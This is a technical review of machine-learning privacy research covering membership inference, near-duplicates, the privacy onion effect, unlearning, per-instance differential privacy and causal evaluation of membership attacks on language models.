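They used this ratio to search CIFAR-10 for natural near-duplicates. They trained 1,000 networks on random subsets of 20,000 images and considered only images with above-median self-influence. The image with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image influenced its prediction by 0.6681. The two were visibly near-duplicates, as were the pairs for the five images with the next lowest ratios.

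We would expect equal influences if either image of a pair is enough for the model to learn both. Half of the models trained without the first image still have the second, so the first has only half the influence it would have alone, and the same is true of the second. In a large group of near-duplicates, every member's self-influence could fall below the median, so this search probably finds pairs more easily than larger groups. We also can't tell from six examples how many near-duplicates the search misses.

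### Four possible training sets

Near-duplicates also cause errors in membership inference, especially when someone uses it to prove that a developer trained on a particular document. Liu and colleagues distinguish four cases, depending on whether the exact record and its near-duplicates were in the training data.

| | No near-duplicates in training | Near-duplicates in training |
|---|---|---|
| Record absent | Neither | Near-duplicates only |
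| Record present | Record only | Both |

A standard test compares "record only" with "neither". An auditor who sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate has therefore controlled the errors only for records with no near-duplicates in the training data. If a share $\pi$ of absent records do have near-duplicates there, the actual rate is

$$(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{neither}}+\pi\,\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{near-duplicates only}}.$$

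To measure the second rate, Liu and colleagues used passages from CC-News, a collection of online news. They chose 200 with natural near-duplicates, such as syndicated versions of the same story, and 100 without any as controls. They then fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained half the models on the near-duplicates, and included or left out each exact passage at random.

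At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, LiRA classified 99.7% of the absent passages as members when their near-duplicates were in the training data. Without near-duplicates, LiRA was about 62 times as likely to classify a passage as a member if the model had trained on it. With near-duplicates, it was equally likely to do so whether or not the model had trained on the passage, so the classification was no evidence of membership. If 5% of absent passages had near-duplicates in the training data, the overall false-positive rate would be about 6% instead of 1%.

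The 99.7% comes from LiRA with a separate threshold for each passage. With a single threshold for all passages, the false-positive rate was 61% at a nominal rate of 1% and 88% at a nominal rate of 5%. For the control passages it was 1.2% at the nominal 5%, so the near-duplicates caused the errors. Four other membership scores had false-positive rates between 58% and 97% at the same nominal 5%. In a second experiment, on Wikipedia passages and the smaller GPT-2, near-duplicates raised LiRA's false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%.

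### Why classifiers and language models differ

Besides the problem of false accusations, the exact record may have no detectable effect when its near-duplicates are also in the training data. Liu and colleagues found that this depends on the training task.

In image classification, near-duplicates of a training record mostly replaced its effect on the model. Researchers added eight slightly transformed copies of each of 48 CIFAR-10 images, with the same label, which enlarged the training set by less than 1%. For the 24 most vulnerable images, the attack advantage (here twice the AUC's distance from 0.5) fell from 0.55 to 0.11. This fall depended on the copies sharing both the image's content and its label, since adding unrelated images of the same class made almost no difference and adding near-duplicates with a wrong label raised the advantage to 0.79.

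The copies raised the score for the correct label by 5.45 in models trained without the original, but by only 3.10 in models trained with it. Both groups of models then predicted the correct label with high confidence, leaving little difference for an attacker to detect.

In language modelling, more of the exact text's effect remained. The table gives the AUC for three comparisons, where 0.5 is chance. Each comparison uses one threshold for all records, which partly explains the low CIFAR-10 values. AG-News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

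| Data and task | Record only vs neither | Near-duplicates only vs neither | Both vs near-duplicates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classification | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| AG-News, classification | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| CC-News, language modelling | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| AG-News, language modelling | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The two AG-News rows come from a controlled comparison that used GPT-2 with the same articles and the same related texts (here, paraphrases) and changed only the task. Detection of an article's own effect fell to near chance when the model learned to name the article's topic, but the effect remained fully detectable when the model learned to predict the text. This is good evidence that the task causes the difference, although the classifier's score started at only 0.61 and so had little room to fall.

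A likely explanation is that a classifier needs only the right label, which a near-duplicate supplies, while a language model has to predict every token, and each further exposure to the text lowers its loss a little more. Liu and colleagues found that adding a ninth exact copy of a passage to the training data still had a clearly detectable effect, with an advantage of 0.74. The explanation also fits the results of Meeus and colleagues, where language model records with near-duplicates kept about a third of their self-influence.

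The remaining effect is hard to use as proof. If an auditor can detect one more exact copy on top of eight others, the signal reflects how often the text appeared in training, and to interpret it the auditor needs to know how many near-duplicates were in the data. Liu and colleagues tested auditors who knew of only some members of a family of eight. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 70% when the auditor included one near-duplicate in the shadow models' training data, 19% with two and 6% with four.

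An auditor could instead raise the threshold until even records with near-duplicates rarely cause a false positive. On CC-News, this lowered the worst false-positive rate from 88% to 5%. But the share of members found fell from 34% to zero for passages without near-duplicates, and from 99% to 17% for those with them.

### Deduplication and paraphrases

Developers often remove near-duplicates before training. Liu and colleagues tested whether this solves the problem by removing near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.8 or more, a common threshold, and training the models again. They measured similarity as the number of five-token sequences that two passages share, divided by the number that appear in either.

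The less similar copies that survived still caused errors. The false-positive rate, nominally 5%, was 92% for passages whose closest near-duplicate had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% when the similarity was between 0.7 and 0.8.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such imperfect copies contribute. They inserted artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them into the training data of four language models, then calculated how many exact copies would have made the passages equally easy to detect. A copy with 10 tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced as 0.13 to 0.19.

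Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens that had already been deduplicated at the document level. For passages that still appeared about 1,000 times word for word, they estimated about 4,000 further copies with at most 14 edits. Stricter filters remove any passage that shares 50 consecutive tokens with another, but thousands of altered copies would still remain. The researchers chose these passages for their frequent repetition, so the counts are weak evidence about a typical sentence.

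Paraphrases have a much weaker effect. When Liu and colleagues replaced the CC-News near-duplicates with paraphrases that shared almost no five-word sequences with the originals, the false-positive rate, nominally 5%, fell from 88% to 10%. Shilov and colleagues found that a paraphrase counted as 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, with higher values for paraphrases that kept more of the original wording. Most of the effect therefore comes from shared wording rather than shared meaning. Training intensity matters too, since the AG-News models made several passes over their data and the presence of paraphrases was easy to detect (AUC of 0.89).

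### Exposure of a record and exposure of its content

A record is exposed if an attacker can tell whether that exact record was in the training data. Its content is exposed if the model reveals what the record contains, or that it trained on that content, regardless of which copy it learned from. For a unique record, these two kinds of exposure usually occur together. Near-duplicates can reduce the first while increasing the second. As Liu and colleagues increased the number of near-duplicates per CIFAR-10 image from 1 to 16, an attacker's advantage in detecting the exact image fell from 0.09 to 0.01, while the advantage in detecting the near-duplicates rose from 0.12 to 0.48.

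Near-duplicates lower both a record's self-influence and its exposure, so self-influence is a reasonable guide to how exposed the record is. But the exposure of the record's content depends on the combined influence of all the copies, so self-influence predicts it poorly.

A model can still complete a passage word for word after every exact copy has been removed from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained again. The new models still completed up to 40% of them, and the researchers found near-duplicates in the data for every one of these passages they checked. Deleting all text that shared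 even five consecutive tokens with a passage cut the figure to about 1%, and many of the passages the models could still complete were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Content exposure usually matters more for a person's privacy. If five web pages list someone's home address and a model repeats it, the address is exposed even if no attacker can prove which page the model trained on. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) makes a similar argument about language data. Private information can be spread over texts by several people, and the person it concerns may have contributed no data. Withholding any one record then does not guarantee that person's privacy.

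Sometimes membership itself is sensitive, as in a study of patients with a particular disease. Even then, an attacker wants to know whether a patient took part, not which of several similar scans the model trained on, so the relevant test compares models trained with and without all of that patient's records.

The same problem affects differential privacy when its guarantee covers single records. If a person's information appears in five records, bounding the effect of removing all five requires applying the inequality five times. The probability of any outcome can then change by a factor of up to $e^{5\varepsilon}$ instead of $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this raises the limit from about 2.7 to about 148.

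Proving that a developer used a particular document requires record exposure. For example, a newspaper may want to show that a developer copied an article from its website, but the developer could have obtained a syndicated version elsewhere. If near-duplicates might have been in the training data, a high membership score, or even a word-for-word completion, does not prove which version the developer used.

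The problem may be worst for pretraining data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted how often each text occurred in the training data of models whose complete data are public. Loss-based evidence of membership was indistinguishable from noise for texts with 1 to 1,000 copies and appeared only above that. A text with more than 1,000 copies is likely to have many possible sources, so the evidence is strongest for the texts whose source is hardest to identify.

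Liu and colleagues recommend that an auditor who cannot rule out near-duplicates report only whether the model trained on the record or a near-duplicate of it. On CC-News, the presence of near-duplicates was detectable with an AUC of 0.98. Establishing which copy the developer used requires inspecting the training data or the logs of its collection.

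## What happens when exposed points are removed or protected

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini and colleagues found that deleting the most exposed training points and retraining the model protects privacy much less than expected, because other points become exposed instead.

### Deleting the most exposed images

Carlini and colleagues scored the exposure of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by attacking 200,000 models with LiRA. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on random halves of the remaining 45,000 and repeated the attack. The table gives the attack's true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

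| Images attacked | Training data | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | Halves of the full dataset | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed images | Halves of the full dataset | 0.1% |
| The 45,000 less exposed images | Halves of the reduced dataset | 0.6% |

Deleting the 5,000 most exposed images lowered the share of members that the attack finds from 1.5% to 0.6%. If exposure were a fixed property of each image, the share would have fallen to 0.1%. Before the deletion, a model trained on half of the full dataset has 25,000 members, and the attack finds about 375 of them, of which only about 23 are outside the 5,000 most exposed. After the deletion, the attack finds about 135 of the 22,500 members.

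The "onion effect" gets its name because removing the outer layer of exposed points uncovers another. Deleting the images in 50 rounds of 100 and recomputing the scores after each round gave almost the same result. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100.

### Explanations that failed

Carlini and colleagues tested four other explanations on CIFAR-10 and rejected them all.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
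|---|---|---|
| Noise in the exposure scores | Score the images with two separate batches of 100,000 models | Both batches gave almost the same list |
| A smaller dataset | Delete 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed | The attack did as well as on the full dataset |
| Limited capacity | Replace the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images | The other images stayed as exposed as after deletion alone |
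| Duplicates | Remove 5,275 duplicate images first | The effect remained |

The capacity explanation is that a network has limited capacity for memorising outliers, so deleting some lets it memorise others. If this were right, new outliers should have used up the freed capacity and protected the remaining images again, but they did not.

### How ordinary points become outliers

Carlini and colleagues favour the explanation that a point is an outlier only relative to the rest of the data, so when the most extreme points are removed, the next most extreme become outliers.

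Removing an influential training point can make another point influential. For example, a support vector machine is a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training points. Suppose it separates healthy people from ill people by one blood value. The healthy people have values of 1, 2 and 3, and the ill people have values of 7, 8 and 9. The boundary is at 5, halfway between 3 and 7. Deleting the person at 2 would not move it, so that person has no influence. But if the person at 3 is deleted, the boundary moves to 4.5, and the person at 2 now helps to determine it. Deleting that person as well would move it to 4.

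Linear regression has a similar property. Let $h_{ij}$ be how far the prediction for point $j$ moves when the recorded value of point $i$ rises by one unit. Deleting point $i$ changes the leverage of point $j$ from $h_{jj}$ to

$$h_{jj} + \frac{h_{ij}^2}{1-h_{ii}}.$$

Deleting a point therefore never lowers another point's leverage. If two people have the same unusual features and each has a leverage of 0.45, deleting one raises the other's leverage to 0.82. The person who remains is more exposed if the model also predicts their recorded value badly.

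To look for this effect in neural networks, Carlini and colleagues chose target images and searched for training images whose presence made the attack less successful on those targets. For each training image, they calculated the attack's success rate on the target across all the models trained without that image. They then deleted the 25 images for which this rate was highest and trained again. The table shows the attacker's average advantage, where 0 is equivalent to guessing.

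| Ten target images in each group | Before deletion | After deleting 25 chosen images per target |
|---|---|---|
| Images most affected by the original deletion | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Random images | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Images that were almost impossible to attack | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the most affected images, deleting all 5,000 had raised the advantage to 0.80, so deleting 25 well-chosen images accounts for more than half of that rise. Most of an image's protection therefore comes from a few similar outliers. This also explains why the CIFAR-100 images gave no protection, since they were too unlike the CIFAR-10 images.

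Carlini and colleagues chose the first group of images for their large increases, so that group shows how the effect works but not its usual size. The random images are a better guide to the effect's size for a typical image, although there were only ten.

Removing points can also change how much the remaining ones contribute to a model's accuracy. In *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024) estimated this contribution, or importance, using an approximate Shapley value. When they removed the most important images, images that had seemed unimportant became more important. Important images were also easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 10.2 times as high for them as for unimportant ones. However, important images had lower losses on average, so they are not simply the badly fitted outliers at the top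 of LiRA's rankings.

### Other people's data in language models

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person's data affects what a language model reveals about others. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text with real email addresses inserted, each appearing once. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts and counted the training addresses in its output.

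To study the effect of adding data, the researchers built ten datasets, each adding another tenth of the addresses to the previous one. A model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, and one trained on all of them revealed 283. Part of this increase is expected because there were more addresses to find. But the number revealed from the first tenth, which was in every dataset, also rose more than sevenfold. The exact factor is uncertain because the counts were small. If the first tenth accounted for a tenth of the 283, or about 28 addresses, its starting count would have been around four.

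New data can also make a model reveal an address that it saw earlier in training but did not reveal at the time. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed text containing the same names from the later training data and repeated that stage of training, the model no longer revealed 167 of them (94%). Shared names probably contribute, but some of these addresses would have disappeared anyway. In a separate test on four addresses, the model revealed an address only about 36% of the time when the later data was replaced with other random text, which suggests that about 64% would disappear without targeting shared names.

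To study removal, researchers deleted every address that the model had leaked, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the prompts. The new model leaked different addresses. After four rounds, the same prompts produced none. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also caused the model to leak new ones, whereas deleting random images had made no difference on CIFAR-10.

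To check whether chance in training could explain this, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the unchanged data. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. But all five used the same data order and starting parameters, so they differed only through small variations in GPU calculations. Deleting addresses also shifts the boundaries between training blocks, which could change what the model memorises regardless of whose addresses are missing.

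The newly revealed addresses were already relatively probable under the original model, which suggests that they were close to being memorised. In the removal experiments, the model always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt produced only one continuation. Deleting one address may therefore let the next most likely one appear. In that case, the second address would not necessarily be more strongly memorised than before, but its owner would still lose privacy.

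### What this means for deletion requests

Both studies removed data by retraining the model without it, which is the most reliable way to honour a deletion request. Even a perfect deletion method would therefore leave other people with the same extra exposure.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that "unlearning" is now used for two different goals. They propose "untraining" for removing the influence of specific examples, so that the model matches one retrained without them. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, so that the model matches one that never trained on any example of it. Fulfilling a person's deletion request is untraining, while removing knowledge of how to make weapons is unlearning.

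Untraining an ordinary photograph of a cat should leave a model able to recognise the cat, because it can learn to do so from other photographs. Membership inference is a suitable test of untraining but not of unlearning, because a model may show no sign of having trained on the examples in a removal request and still have learned the concept from others.

Untraining a point with low self-influence and low cross-influence requires almost no change to the model, so a developer might leave the model as it is. This can fail when there are several deletion requests. If two people contribute similar rare images, and training on either one is enough for the model to classify both correctly, each image has a self-influence of zero. The developer could then ignore either request on its own, but a model retrained without both images would classify neither correctly. So the developer has to compare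 the current model with one trained without any of the data people have asked to delete so far.

Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that deletions by other people can expose a record that an attack previously failed on. Because the attack failed, the developer may have decided that a deletion request needed no action, or the person may have decided not to make one. They also suggest that an attacker could cause this exposure deliberately by requesting the deletion of records that hide a target. They did not test this through a real deletion process, and the attacker would have to control those records.

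The problem is harder to correct once a company has released a model's parameters. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who requests deletion after such a release. A test that found no significant leakage across the whole dataset provides little evidence about that person's own exposure. If the company has deleted the training data, it can no longer compare models trained with and without the person's record.

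### Choosing test examples for audits

A list of exposed points is still useful for testing how much a training method leaks in the worst case. A developer can make such a list from one trained model, as Dorseuil and colleagues do, or use published examples to learn what exposed points look like.

Aerni and colleagues showed how much the choice of test points matters. They used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the attack's success on each image separately. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

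| Images tested | True-positive rate |
|---|---|
| All images together | 4% |
| The 500 most exposed images together | 63% |
| The single most exposed image | 99.9% |

Measuring exposure on even the 500 most exposed images understates the worst case, because exposure falls quickly down the ranking. But measuring it for a single image takes thousands of models, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only one error per thousand models trained without that image.

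Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend canaries, which are artificial test examples that imitate the most exposed points. They added 500 mislabelled images to the data and included each one in half of 64 models. Each canary was left out of 32 models, which gives 16,000 results for canaries that were not trained on, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack did almost as well on these canaries as on the single most exposed image.

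Good canaries must not help the model learn one another. The most exposed images include boats on land, but if an auditor added 500 such pictures, they would no longer be unusual and each would be less exposed, which is the onion effect in reverse. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because a model cannot predict one from the others. They are less suitable for training methods that ignore labels, so the auditor has to choose canaries to suit the method.

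Regulation may also require attention to the individuals most at risk. According to Brännvall and colleagues, draft guidelines that the European Data Protection Board published in July 2026 treat a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every individual in it. The draft also covers AI models, but does not explain how to validate a test. Brännvall and colleagues recommend that test reports include results for the most vulnerable records and state the smallest leak the test could detect and the conditions that would require retesting. The onion effect suggests that deleting even a few records should be one of those conditions.

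### Reducing the influence of exposed points

A developer could also keep the exposed points and limit their effect on training. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* suggests aiming defences at outliers that lie far from the centre of their class. Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10. They gave each image a score $t$, the gap between its mean logits in models trained with and without it, divided by their combined spread. They then trained again with random noise in the gradients, giving each image the weight

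$$w = e^{-\max(0,\,\alpha t-\beta)}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, an image with a score of 1 keeps its full weight, while one with a score of 3 keeps less than 2% of it. Combining noise with these weights reduced the measured privacy risk at least tenfold while maintaining accuracy.

A weight of 2% is close to deletion, so other images could become exposed. The final attack covered the whole dataset and would have counted these images, but a few highly exposed ones may barely change a rate measured over 50,000 images. The method also has no formal guarantee.

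Protecting every point may work better than protecting selected ones. The standard way to do this is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise at every training step. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, using so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was meaningless. The tuned version still leaked less than the five other defences they tested, at similar accuracy.

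### Per-instance differential privacy

Per-instance differential privacy replaces the uniform guarantee of ordinary differential privacy with a separate privacy loss, $\varepsilon(S,i)$, for each point $i$ in a particular dataset $S$. For every set $R$ of possible outcomes, it requires

$$\Pr[A(S)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon(S,i)}\Pr[A(S^{\setminus i})\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality with $S$ and $S^{\setminus i}$ exchanged. As Wang points out, taking the largest privacy loss over all datasets and all points gives back the ordinary guarantee.

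*Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calculates privacy guarantees for individual training points under DP-SGD. The usual analysis assumes that a point could change every update by the maximum the method allows. In practice, many batches produce similar updates, so adding one more typical point often changes little. The paper measures how much a point changes the updates and uses the point's expected privacy loss at each step, instead of the privacy loss for the worst model training could reach.

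For some points, this lowered $\varepsilon$ by more than a factor of ten. Guarantees were stronger for points with similar neighbours than for outliers, and for correctly classified points than for misclassified ones. This helps explain why attacks on models trained with DP-SGD fail for many points even when the ordinary guarantee is weak.

These figures can also predict how much work deleting a point will take. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, estimated each point's privacy loss from the size of its gradients during training. They proved that a point can be untrained by continuing to train on the remaining data with added noise, in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the point's privacy loss. In experiments, points with higher privacy losses took more steps to untrain, even without added noise.

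A per-instance differential privacy guarantee depends on the rest of the data. If a point is safe because it has similar neighbours, deleting them can weaken its guarantee, as in the onion effect. Ordinary differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for every dataset.

A related approach, individual differential privacy, lets people choose their own privacy limits. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) found that other people's choices can still affect a person's risk. In the method studied, training uses a person's data less often if that person chooses a stricter limit, and must then use other people's data more often to keep the average batch size constant. For example, if the average sampling rate is 10% and half the people drop to 5%, the others must rise to 15%.

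The method adjusts the noise so that everyone still gets the promised $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. But an attacker's chance of success can differ between two training methods that satisfy the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Kaiser and colleagues showed that people could coordinate their choices to make someone else easier to attack, and succeeded against 62% of the individuals they targeted. They propose that the guarantee also limit this extra risk.

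### When a privacy figure leaks data

Because a per-instance privacy loss depends on everyone's data, telling people their own figures can reveal information about others. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, demonstrate this with a noisy count. Suppose that a hospital counts its patients with a disease and publishes the result plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. An attacker knows that she is not in the data and that including her would raise the count by one. If the true count is $q$ and the published figure is $o$, her privacy loss for that particular output is

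$$\varepsilon = \frac{|2o-2q-1|}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the hospital tells her this figure, she can solve for the true count:

$$q = o - \tfrac12 \pm \sigma^2\varepsilon.$$

For example, if the true count is 40, the published figure is 43.2 and the variance is 16, then her privacy loss is 0.16875 and the two solutions are 40 and 45.4. The count must be a whole number, so she can recover the exact count of 40 despite the noise.

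Wang's original paper left open how to publish each person's privacy loss. Redberg and Wang add noise to the calculation and publish a function that anyone can apply to their own data. The function gives each person an upper limit on their privacy loss that holds with high probability and does not depend directly on anyone else's sensitive data. Publishing it adds to the privacy loss, though they report that the increase is small. Their analysis assumes a convex loss, as in logistic regression, so it does not cover deep networks.

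## Evidence from large language models that cannot be retrained

A training point's influence is the difference between a model trained with that point and one trained without it, but a large deployed language model is trained only once. Outsiders lack the data and computing power to retrain it, and even its developer would rarely repeat pretraining to learn about one document. Researchers therefore either draw statistical conclusions from the finished model or run controlled experiments on smaller ones.

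### Inclusion as a treatment

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat including a document in the training data like giving a patient a drug. The outcome is the document's membership score, such as minus the model's loss on it. Each document $i$ has two possible scores, $Y_i(1)$ if the model trains on it and $Y_i(0)$ if it does not. A single model reveals only one of the two, so nobody can observe the effect on that document. Researchers can estimate only an average over many documents, the average treatment effect:

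$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)].$$

If the score is minus the loss, $\tau$ is the average self-influence on the loss. The table shows three designs for estimating it.

| Design | New trainings | What decides membership | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs | One per tested document | A coin toss | Chance |
| One run | One | A coin toss for each tested document | Chance and interference |
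| Finished model | None | The developer's choice of data | Chance, interference and confounding |

The many-run design is a randomised trial. The members' average score minus the non-members' average is an unbiased estimate of $\tau$, but when scores lie between 0 and 1, estimating $\tau$ to within 0.1 can take about 400 training runs.

### Interference within one run

If all the documents are tested on the same model, including any one of them changes the model that scores the others. Vaccine trials have the same problem, because vaccinating one person can protect another. The coin tosses still make members and non-members comparable, so the difference between their average scores is correct on average over many such runs. But the scores from one run depend on each other, so testing more documents does not necessarily bring the estimate closer to $\tau$.

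Even and colleagues prove that it does if training is stable enough, meaning that replacing one training point barely changes the model. They measure stability with two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, limits how much a replacement can change the average loss on new examples. The second, $\beta$, limits how much it can change the loss on any other training point. With $n$ tested documents, the error is of the order of

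$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \alpha\sqrt n + \beta\sqrt n.$$

The first term is sampling error, and the other two come from interference. For a convex loss with a penalty on large weights, $\alpha$ is roughly one divided by the number of training points. With a million training points and 10,000 tested documents, the first term is about 0.01 and the second about 0.0001, so $\alpha$ has little effect.

The difficulty is showing that $\beta$ is small for a language model that reads each document once. For a model that fits every training point perfectly, $\beta$ is zero because each loss stays at zero whichever other point changes. The language model fits its data much less closely, so this argument does not apply to it, although its $\beta$ may still be small.

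### Confounding in a finished model

Researchers often test a finished model by treating documents published before its training cutoff as members of the training set and later documents as non-members. The two groups differ in date, topic and style. A model may predict an article from before the cutoff better because it trained on other reports of the same events, even if it never trained on that article. Researchers who simply compare the two groups will count this advantage as memorisation.

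The correction gives more weight to the non-members that most resemble members. A classifier first learns to distinguish members from non-members by their content, which gives an estimate of the propensity $\pi(x)$, the probability that a document with content $x$ is a member. The estimated effect is then

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{members}} Y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{non-members}} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{1-\pi(x_i)}\,Y_i,$$

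where $n_1$ is the number of members.

For example, suppose there are equal numbers of members and non-members, and old articles make up 90% of the members but only 10% of the non-members. Suppose also that old articles score 0.8 and new ones 0.5, whether or not the model trained on them. The members average 0.77 and the non-members 0.53, a gap of 0.24 even though the true effect is zero. The propensity is 0.9 for old articles and 0.1 for new ones, so the formula gives each old non-member a weight of 9 and each new one a weight of 1/9. The non-members' weighted average is then 0.77, and the gap disappears.

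Propensity weighting works only if every kind of document found among the members could also occur among the non-members. If all the members are older than all the non-members, no weighting can correct for age. The estimate also becomes unstable as propensities approach 1, because a single non-member with a propensity of 0.99 counts 99 times.

Even and colleagues checked the correction in two experiments where they could also remove the confounding by drawing non-members from the same source as the members. In the first, most members were clean CIFAR-10 images and most non-members were noisy ones. In the second, they fine-tuned the language model Pythia-70M on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members.

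| Attack's AUC | Raw | Corrected | Non-members from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Press statement titles | above 0.95 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

They then applied the correction to Pythia-12B, a pretrained model with 12 billion parameters. On scientific papers and code, where members and non-members differed most, the uncorrected attack appeared to work well, but the correction removed most of its success. The correction had less effect on Wikipedia, Hacker News and general web pages, where the two groups differed less.

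This result suggests that Pythia-12B memorised little of the tested text on average, but there was no retrained model to check it against. The correction also had the largest effect where its weights are least reliable. Even if the average is right, a few documents could still be strongly exposed.

### Retraining on a smaller scale

The strongest controlled evidence on pretraining comes from *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. The researchers pretrained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of web pages, so there was no confounding. The largest pool held about 100 million pages. The researchers then attacked the models with LiRA, mostly using 128 shadow models.

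The table shows results for models trained on one pass through their data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.678 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

The attack always did better than guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Doubling the number of shadow models to well over 128 hardly helped. The lack of a trend with model size is hard to interpret. In a separate experiment with different learning rates, the 140-million-parameter model gave an AUC of 0.573 after one pass instead of 0.678, so differences between sizes may reflect details of training. When all the models trained on the same number of pages, about 8.3 million, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

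Repeating the data raised the AUC. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its full dataset, but 0.744 after two passes through half of it. With ten passes, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

### Verdicts on single documents

To test how reliable the verdicts on individual pages were, the researchers trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so pages, changing only the random seed that sets the batch order. The AUC varied little (0.752 ± 0.007), but the verdicts on many pages changed.

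They measured this with the flip rate, the chance that the attack gives different verdicts on the same page for two of the models. If the attack labels a page a member for a share $q$ of the models, the flip rate is $2q(1-q)$, which peaks at 0.5 when $q = 0.5$. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. About 40% of members had a flip rate of at least 0.4, so the attack labeled each of them a member for between 28% and 72% of the models.

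*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* concludes that a correct verdict on such a page reflects the seed and is not reliable evidence of membership, which may be too strong. Suppose the attack calls a page a member in half of the trainings that include it and 2% of those that leave it out. A "member" verdict is then 25 times as likely if the page was in the data, which is considerable evidence. A "non-member" verdict is weak evidence that the page was left out, because the attack misses the page half the time when it was included. These models trained on about a thirtieth of the usual amount of data for their size, which makes attacks easier, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary pretraining.

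The order of the data probably explains some of the flips, since a page can come late in one run and early in another. In the 140-million-parameter model, the attack did about as well as guessing on pages seen during most of training, but did better on pages seen near the end. Longer pages and pages with unusual words were also more exposed.

These results all concern membership, but the researchers also tested whether the model would reproduce text. They used the 1,000 pages that LiRA most confidently called members, 713 of which were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each page and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was 0.0067, and most were below $10^{-43}$. Membership scores were not correlated with these probabilities. However, this small model reproduced almost nothing after one pass over its training data,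 so the test is weak evidence about larger models that do reproduce text.

### When fine-tuning stores personal details

Companies often fine-tune a model on a small set of sensitive records, training on each record several times. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied when such models memorise personal details. They split the records randomly into two halves and trained one model on each half. They scored each detail by subtracting its log-probability under the model that hadn't trained on its record from its log-probability under the model that had, averaged over the detail's tokens.

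This score roughly measures influence. It resembles counterfactual memorisation estimated from one model trained with the record and one without, so it is noisy for a single record but useful for averages. To measure membership, the study also tested how well several scores separate details in the training data from new ones. The data included student essays containing real names and contact details, invented job applications, and medical cases with made-up patient numbers.

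Memorisation kept rising long after the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) reached its minimum, and levelled off only after about ten times as many passes. Stopping training at the minimum prevented much of this memorisation. On the job applications, memorisation hardly began before that point, but on the essays it rose from the start, because the model stored the email addresses and phone numbers in them while it was still learning to predict ordinary prose.

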